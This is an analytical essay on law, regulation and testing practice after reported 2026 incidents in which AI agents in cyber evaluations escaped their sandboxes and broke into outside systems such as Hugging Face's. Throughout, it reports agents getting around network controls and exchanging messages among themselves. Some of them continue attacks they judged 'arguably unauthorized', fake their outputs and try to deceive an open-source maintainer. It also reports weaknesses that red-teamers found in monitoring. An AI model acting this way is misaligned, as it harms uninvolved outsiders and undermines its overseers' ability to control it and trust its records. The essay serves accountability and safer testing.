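AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Without it, a developer might have claimed that the model's unexpected decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the victim's loss, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

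The law doesn't create a duty, make a financial loss recoverable or establish the intent that a hacking offence requires. A developer can still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI couldn't argue that it isn't responsible because the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that nobody could have known the model would find this flaw. A jury may have trouble telling these arguments apart, because a model's autonomy is often what makes its behaviour hard to foresee.

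AB 316 also refers to harm to the plaintiff. That wording is easy to apply when Hugging Face sues, but harder when the attorney general sues for the people of California, most of whom were not harmed. As a state law, AB 316 also can't change the elements of a federal offence.

### Demands from other states

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told him to preserve records about the July attack and any earlier intrusions, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also wanted OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to use advanced hacking methods until it had shown it could run them in a controlled way.

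The letter doesn't bind OpenAI as a court order would, though destroying the records after receiving it could bring penalties in a later lawsuit. Its most ambitious demand, the last, is for a conditional halt rather than a permanent ban, which would also end useful safety tests. The attorneys general didn't specify what would satisfy them, and it isn't obvious that 15 state law offices could judge whether a sandbox is secure. A halt of a few weeks while an outside expert inspected the containment would have been a small burden on OpenAI compared with another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

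Alabama went further three weeks later, when its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which compels a company to answer. California's experience suggests the answers may still contain little detail. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, also sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

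These inquiries are separate from the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October, although six of those states had signed the August letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the lawsuits as coordinated. The Associated Press reports that they concern what ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, especially children. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 has the same focus, though the Florida Attorney General also calls the danger a public nuisance. A victory in any of these cases would do little to clarify what a developer owes people who never used its product.

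### Lawsuits by campaign groups

Private groups can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. Four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that developers have been investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

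A group that sues to stop the development of new models must first show that it lost money or property itself. California's supreme court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it held that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to deal with a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it didn't do so just to prepare the lawsuit. A group that spent money helping the public respond to AI attacks might therefore qualify. Getting the order would be much harder. A judge is unlikely to shut down most of an industry over the 2026 escapes, because much less would have prevented them, and for several it would have been enough to close an internet connection.

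Bot Mutiny reports that another nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so a group that is neither would probably have to sue over a violation through section 17200. Proving knowledge would again be a problem, since most of the offences in section 502 require the defendant to have acted knowingly.

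### Europe's inquiries and the research exemption

A regulator can act without a victim or a lawsuit, if the law it enforces covers the conduct. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers under the EU's AI Act, order them to correct failures and fine them. Its AI Office has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered weren't enough, as Constantin (2026) reported from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The questions cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

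These are only questions. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Stanciuc notes that a decision on formal proceedings could slip to January. The Commission may not have the power to punish an escape during a test at all, because three parts of the Act leave research out:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes models that somebody developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
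- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. This exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions.
- The definition of a general-purpose model, which SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals* reproduces, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. He thought it would be a stretch to say that a developer had put an agent into service because it escaped. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the office wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging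 Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is more convincing. The article depends on whether a model is on the market, not how it affects the market, and it doesn't contain the official's test. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, so an accidental escape doesn't qualify. A developer that left internet access open on purpose, as Britain's AI Security Institute did, would come closer to meeting the definition. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, finds the boundary between laboratory and real-world use unclear and calls for clearer guidance.

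The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55 of the Act, which requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from its development as well as from its sale or use. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that such developers must keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI tested it. If it was on sale in Europe, OpenAI can't easily argue that the model had not yet reached the market. Stanciuc's account of the Commission's thinking fits this approach, because it treats the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

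*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives the wider reading some further support. In it, Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of the EU's technology policy, said that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the market. It would be odd for the Act to require evaluations but not cover the danger they may pose to people. But a law can require a test without regulating how safely it is carried out, and other laws may already regulate that. Article 2(8) requires exempt research to follow the rest of EU law, including the rules on personal data.

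The hardest case for the Commission is a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, because the pre-market exemption might cover it forever. Article 2(6), which exempts purely scientific work, is a weaker defense because OpenAI uses these tests to decide how to protect its products, which is hardly a purely scientific purpose. If either exemption applies, a developer could avoid the Act by running its most dangerous tests on models it never releases.

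Even the wider reading would protect only some outsiders. The official's test requires an effect on the EU market, and the Commission has asked whether the breaches hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission could argue that there was such an effect for Hugging Face, which has customers there, but probably not for a small website outside Europe.

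## What careful testing requires

Courts and regulators mostly act after an escape, when an outsider has already lost data or had to rebuild its servers. Prevention depends on the developer, because outsiders usually don't know that a test is happening. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each published changes to their testing. These changes overlap a good deal, and together they show fairly clearly what reasonable care now involves.

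### Before the test begins

A developer should first decide whether it needs the test, and whether it needs every task in it. According to OpenAI, tasks that no model had solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. Unsolved tasks help developers recognise a stronger model, so they shouldn't all be dropped. But some of these tasks may have had no solution, and a model that keeps trying an impossible task has a reason to look outside the test for help. Anthropic and AISI now check that their tasks can be solved. This won't prevent all such behaviour, since AISI found that agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to succeed.

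The developer should assume that the model may be more capable than expected, because the test is meant to find out what it can do. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A simple safeguard against outdated judgements is to approve a set-up only for a particular model, so that a stronger one needs new approval.

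Containment should be strong enough to hold even if the model is more dangerous than the developer expects. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so one mistake was enough to expose outsiders. It has since moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that had one. OpenAI says it now puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk work and blocks even indirect internet access, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content. AISI is adding finer controls to its cyber tests and will require staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default.

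Somebody then has to verify that the isolation works. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure went unnoticed from April to July because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic now wants the isolation checked before every evaluation. It also asks testers to have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report any it finds. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

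A developer should repeat the check after any repair. The repeat check should look for new escape routes as well as confirm that the known one is closed, because a model that has found one may find more. OpenAI had closed the escape routes it knew about, but its agents found another the day after testing resumed in July.

The model's instructions should state which systems it may attack and which it must leave alone. Anthropic's prompts had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, and had wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic now advises writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to dismiss evidence that a target is real, but an instruction not to use the internet still applies if the model turns out to have access. AISI hadn't told its agents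 to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that earlier models needed that instruction.

Clear limits would help mainly by preventing honest mistakes. They might not have stopped one of OpenAI's agents, which reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But even when a model ignores its instructions, a written limit gives whoever is monitoring the test a definite rule to enforce.

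### While it runs and afterwards

None of the three organisations was watching these tests closely enough to intervene. OpenAI had systems that read a model's written reasoning as it works, but it hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of records after its tests had finished. AISI's agents were active from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has built a system that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is introducing live monitoring.

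OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging but probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. They may do worse against new kinds of behaviour. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several.

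An alert is of little use unless someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue even though they had seen agents using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On 19 July, responders began shutting the test down about five and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert.

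Thirty minutes is a demanding deadline for staff, but agents working at the overall rate of the Hugging Face attack, nearly 300 actions an hour, would take almost 150 actions in that time. The software should therefore pause the run first and let people decide whether to restart it. False alarms would interrupt some legitimate tests, but a developer can resume those, whereas it can't undo a data theft. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe problems.

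Restarting an experiment should be harder than stopping it. Whoever wants the results is motivated to believe that a repair has worked, so someone else should also have to approve the restart. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The lack of clarity about this was a serious gap in early July.

The last precaution is to review the records even when no alarm has sounded, since the victims may not notice a break-in. Developers must keep the records where the agent can't change them. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked. Most of these seem to have been tests of the technique, and the investigators didn't see agents successfully alter the original record.

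The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests a good check. Someone picks one important task an agent carried out and tries to work out, from the records alone, the agent's instructions and limits, which outside systems it contacted and who approved its actions. They should also ask which records would still exist after 90 days. Ninety days is too short for these tests, because Anthropic took more than six months to find the case from January 2026.

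### When an outside firm runs the test

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules on isolation, solvable tasks, scope and live monitoring. It says it follows the same rules itself, and it has resumed outside testing on that basis. This is much better than an arrangement in which each company could assume the other had checked the connection.

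The testing firm is best placed to inspect an environment it has built, and the developer can refuse to supply the model until it has seen evidence that the environment is closed. Both should test the connection, because repeating a quick check is far less trouble than dealing with another misunderstanding. One named person at the developer should then authorise the start of the experiment. A testing firm should also have to tell all its customers when it finds a fault, since Irregular's customers used some of the same environments.

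Testing organisations can be targets as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards needs to be sure that the recipient can contain the model and keep criminals out of its systems.

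### Independent investigations and their limits

The organisations reported all of these changes themselves. On 28 July, METR proposed a way for outsiders to examine such claims after something goes wrong. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would keep systematic records of cases in which agents seriously violated the developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth.

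The investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigation would also test the effect of removing parts of that data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

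The investigation at OpenAI in August was much more limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt received about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from a single week that OpenAI had chosen. These included the models' reasoning, which no developer was required to provide. But they couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. They could therefore describe the agents' behavior in detail but couldn't determine whether it would happen again, which is what outsiders most need to know. METR took no payment for the work, which removes one conflict of interest, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI for access.

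Developers also control much of what investigators may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. Anthropic did remove material from a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal.

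Anthropic's reason is legitimate, and a report on an escape might also have to omit details that would help criminals. But if an incident report omitted most of its evidence, an injured outsider would have to trust conclusions that nobody outside the developer could check. Letting a regulator read the full version would protect secrets, and the developer would not be the only one deciding what needs to be secret.

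Outside access has grown since the summer. In the broadest arrangement so far, Anthropic has given METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Under the terms in Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it stresses its right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.

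OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily. Both the Apollo and Transluce pilots focus on how models behave and how well OpenAI detects that behavior. They could reveal whether a model would attack outsiders, but somebody would still have to inspect the containment.

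### Who should approve a dangerous test

Many checks on AI models happen shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such checks couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A rule that applied only at release also wouldn't have covered the research model behind most of that incident. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use in-house, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had already recommended that developers' safety policies cover internal use, with rules on who may use a model and for what, and formal oversight of those decisions. For dangerous tests, this means somebody should approve the test itself, whatever the company's plans for the model.

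The team running a test knows the most about it and can decide the fastest, but it also wants the results and may have become used to the risk. Team approval is reasonable for a routine test in a set-up that has already contained a model of similar ability. Asking a committee to approve each of thousands of runs would be impractical, so any higher approval should cover a whole programme of tests on a particular model.

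An internal board is more detached and can still see confidential material. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leaders. A committee of its foundation's board oversees safety more generally. Both have reviewed the response to the July incident. A board like this could also approve dangerous tests in advance, as long as it had the power to refuse them and the people waiting for the results didn't control it. But its members would still work for a company that gains from the test while strangers bear part of the risk.

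Outside members would give those strangers some representation, as they do on American biosafety committees. An AI developer could appoint a security specialist from a hospital or someone who maintains widely used open-source software. These members would need to see enough to judge the containment, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for saying no. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The same would be true of these members.

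A regulator could apply one standard to every developer and inspect without an invitation. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* supports this idea with the example of nuclear power, though it wrongly says that the United States created an independent regulator before any reactor melted down. The original regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, was also responsible for promoting nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, eight years after a partial meltdown at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. An AI regulator should be independent from the start, so a public body such as AISI shouldn't approve its own dangerous tests.

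Teams would approve their own routine tests, and an internal board would decide on tests of stronger models without safeguards. A committee with outside members would decide on the few tests that could do severe harm if containment failed. A regulator would define these categories, inspect the records and have the power to stop a programme. This would be faster and cheaper than having the regulator approve every test. Until a law creates such a regulator, developers could set up the other three levels of review themselves.

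### Realism against safety

Most of these precautions make a test slower or less like a real attack. An isolated model can't look up a newly discovered flaw or download a tool, so the test may underestimate what the model could do for a criminal. If the developer then releases the model with too little protection, the harm could be far greater than anything that happened in 2026. The model may also easily detect from its isolation that it is in a test, and it might behave better there than elsewhere.

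AISI can fairly argue that its realistic test revealed something important. AISI had never before seen an agent aim this kind of deception at real people, and nobody had told the agent to do it. But it learned this by exposing people who hadn't agreed to take part.

Anthropic has shown that developers can learn similar things with less danger. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. A second model simulated the result of every action, so nothing the trained model did could reach a real computer. The trained model still tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The method has limits. Anthropic wrote the scenarios after learning from real incidents what to look for. Several of its publicly available models also behaved better in the same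 simulations, which may mean that their training made them safer or that the simulations missed something.

The delay from careful testing is easier to accept. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. Large developers that can pause training for weeks can also take a few days to check a sandbox. A delayed safety test makes the public less safe mainly when the developer releases the model on schedule without waiting for the result. The exception is a test that would help defenders prepare for something criminals are about to have. OpenAI expects other models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon, so delaying such a test by several months could do real harm.

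When a test needs something from the internet, stored copies of web pages and software are often enough. A live connection is justified only if using copies would make the result misleading and the tester can reliably stop an agent that goes beyond its task. Anthropic now applies the second condition to outside firms that want to test its unreleased models online.

### One test at three levels of precaution

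Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new research model could break into a hospital's network. It builds an imitation hospital and plans 1,000 runs with the safeguards off. All three levels below include a solvable task, written limits and a monitor that can end a run. The delays are invented.

| | Basic | Strengthened | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No internet, checked before each evaluation | A second independent barrier, and a rehearsal in which the model tries to get out | Machines with no physical link to any outside network |
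| Supervision | Automatic monitor, with all records reviewed afterwards | Staff on call at all hours | Small batches, with a full review before the next one starts |
| Approval | Test team and a colleague from outside it | Internal board | Committee with outside members |
| Added delay | One day | Two weeks | Two months |
| Lost realism | Model can't look anything up, unless the test supplies stored pages | Same as basic | Also excludes anything that depends on an outside service |

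The basic level would be enough for a model no stronger than one the same set-up had already contained. It would also have prevented the Anthropic incidents that began with an open connection. The research model in this example is new and may be better at finding flaws, so the developer should begin at the strengthened level. The extra supervision needn't be a great burden. If the monitor wrongly stopped 2% of the runs and each stop took half an hour to examine, staff would spend ten hours on false alarms.

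Moving to the maximum level needs a stronger reason, because two months is a long delay. Suppose the strengthened level leaves a 1% chance that the programme will harm an outsider, and the maximum level reduces it to 0.1%. If an escape would cost outsiders $2 million on average, the maximum level would save them an expected $18,000, which can't justify the delay. If the model could plausibly spread through real hospitals and the average cost were $500 million, it would save an expected $4.5 million and probably some lives. The developer won't know these figures precisely, but it can usually tell which of the two cases is closer to its own.

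The developer should also move up if the model gets past a barrier in rehearsal, finds previously unknown flaws in the kind of software that contains it, or has escaped before for reasons that nobody fully understands. OpenAI had seen at least the first two by 7 July, so it should have resumed ExploitGym only at the maximum level, if at all. A developer could move back down after the model had completed many runs without probing its barriers, though a stronger model would have to start again.

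If the model escapes its sandbox, even in a rehearsal for the maximum level, the developer should cancel the test. The developer will already know that the model can defeat strong defences, and would learn little more from seeing it break into an imitation hospital.

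## Telling outsiders and authorities

Some escapes will happen however careful developers are, and outsiders can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about the danger. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July 2026, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its own models were responsible.

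### Four duties to inform

A developer could have a duty to tell people about its tests on four occasions:

1. Before it starts a class of dangerous tests, it tells the public about them.
2. When it has reason to think that particular organisations are in unusual danger, it warns them.
3. After an escape, it promptly tells the victims.
4. It reports escapes, and perhaps near misses, to the authorities.

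General public notice lets people prepare and lets them question what the developer is doing. It needn't describe individual tests. A web page updated once or twice a year could state what kinds of attack the developer tests, whether the safeguards are off, whether agents can reach the internet and which outside firms take part. The most useful item would be an emergency contact who answers at any hour, so that a company that finds signs of a developer's involvement knows whom to call. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face then said its own inquiry had turned up the name of an OpenAI machine. Academics who scan the whole internet for research often publish such details already, along with a way to opt out.

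A specific warning is worth sending only if the recipient can act on it. In late May, OpenAI's agents misused six Hugging Face users' access tokens, which had leaked onto the public internet. If OpenAI had passed these on, Hugging Face could have cancelled them and searched for others. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and a search might have found those first. Even that might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software. In its report, OpenAI says staff noticed the agents' internet access in May, but doesn't say they noticed the tokens. A developer can't warn anyone about a danger it hasn't noticed, so whenever agents gain access they shouldn't have, someone needs to find out what they did with it.

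Victims need notice so they can replace stolen credentials, check for further damage, tell their own users and decide whether to claim compensation. The developer should tell them which systems its agents reached and when, what the agents copied, and whether any copies still exist. The developer can send what it knows on the first day and correct the account later.

Authorities can see patterns that no single victim can. A regulator that received reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would soon have noticed that the same testing firm appeared in several of them, and could have told the firm's other customers. Authorities can also check that a developer has told the victims.

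Notifying people about a test is not the same as getting their consent, because consent requires a real chance to refuse. Someone who reads that a developer is testing cyberattacks can refuse only by disconnecting from the internet. By contrast, the sexual partner of a volunteer in an HIV trial can avoid the danger if they know about it.

A developer might also try to use a warning to shift blame to the people it warned. California reduces damages when victims have been careless, so the developer could argue that a website's owner had ignored the warning. That argument would be fair if the warning identified a particular leaked password, but not if it only announced that tests were under way.

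### How long OpenAI and Anthropic took

The two companies' own accounts give these dates for 2026:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April | | The earliest of the three incidents happens, and nobody notices |
| 8–13 May | Agents without the files they need look for ways around the network limits and start leaving each other messages | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, staff notice some of the activity | |
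| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue | |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken it over | |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a software flaw to the maker of that service | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | |
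| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | |
| 19 July | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were involved and tells Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |
| 23 July | | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cyber tests |
| 24 July | | It has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | | It notifies the three organisations and Irregular |
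| 30 July | | It tells the public |

Both companies took much longer to detect the harm than to report it. OpenAI took nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems to realise that its models were involved, and then told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident and another three days to notify the victims. Those three days included a weekend. That is a poor reason to leave an outsider's stolen credentials in use, but the extra delay was short compared with the previous three months.

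OpenAI deserves less credit for its nine days than it seems to, because Hugging Face had already detected the attack itself and announced it. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered break-ins at companies OpenAI had never dealt with. This is a strong argument for telling the public as well as the victim.

OpenAI reported the software flaw to its maker within about a day of discovering the takeover. Security researchers have long reported flaws to the companies that can fix them, but there was no similar custom of telling companies that an agent might attack them.

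For some other incidents, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the delay came before the company discovered the problem and how much came after. OpenAI notified the Australian government nearly three months after a model reached the government's systems, but it isn't clear how long OpenAI had known. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Every incident report should therefore give both the date of the event and the date it was discovered.

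A deadline that starts on the day a developer discovers an incident can only shorten the time it then takes to tell others. OpenAI would easily have met a 72-hour deadline for telling its victim, and Anthropic would have roughly met it. To make developers detect incidents sooner, the law would have to require them to monitor their tests and search their records.

### What California and New York require

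California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. They cover frontier models, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both laws count four kinds of event:

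- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The definition covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
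- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

The reporting rules also cover models that aren't on sale. Developers must state in each report whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The deadlines below come from the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*.

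| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
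| Summaries of internal risk | Confidential, at regular intervals | Confidential, normally every three months |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's deadline is shorter and also better designed. A developer can't postpone it by declining to conclude that an incident has happened, because the clock also starts when the developer knows enough to believe that one has.

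At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That is clearly right for the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

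Whether the fourth category applies is therefore less clear than Snow's answer suggests. OpenAI's agents got around its network controls and faked some of their outputs, though the state could reasonably say that this didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even so, OpenAI had a respectable argument for reporting the incident, and the law didn't prohibit it from filing a report to be safe.

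Legislators in both states had considered wider rules. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) found that a late change to SB 53 required reports of stolen or altered weights only in cases of injury or death. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that the final version limited some categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm. New York's original bill covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm, including some in which a model acted autonomously or escaped human control. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face case. New York adopted California's narrower definition in an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley).

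Even a wider definition wouldn't guarantee that victims are notified. SB 53 lets California share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention the people harmed. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of the reports, anonymised and combined. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose that they have lost data. So if a test agent steals personal data from a company, the company may have to notify its users, even though SB 53 doesn't require the developer to notify the company.

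On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted to require developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

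OpenAI's proposal would make monitoring compulsory, which would address the bigger problem of slow detection. It would help less with incidents where no confidential information was at stake, such as the attempts by AISI's agents to deceive an open-source maintainer. Neither The Next Web's nor Fortune's account of the proposal mentions a duty to tell the victim.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says such rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is a fair concern about continuous monitoring, which is expensive. It is a weak objection to notifying victims, because that costs very little once a developer knows whom its model has harmed.

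California doesn't seem to have amended SB 53 since. The legislative session was nearly over when OpenAI made its request, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still said California needed to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York doesn't seem to have changed the RAISE Act again since March either.

### Chemical plants and their neighbours

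American law already makes some companies tell their neighbours about dangers before an accident. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A site that holds more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report them to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. A local committee, which includes firefighters, health workers, journalists and community groups, uses the information to write an emergency plan. Residents can also see much of the information that sites report.

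If a large enough amount of a listed chemical escapes, the company must immediately tell the planners what it was, how much got out and what precautions people should take, then follow up in writing. The duty doesn't apply if the release exposes only people on the site.

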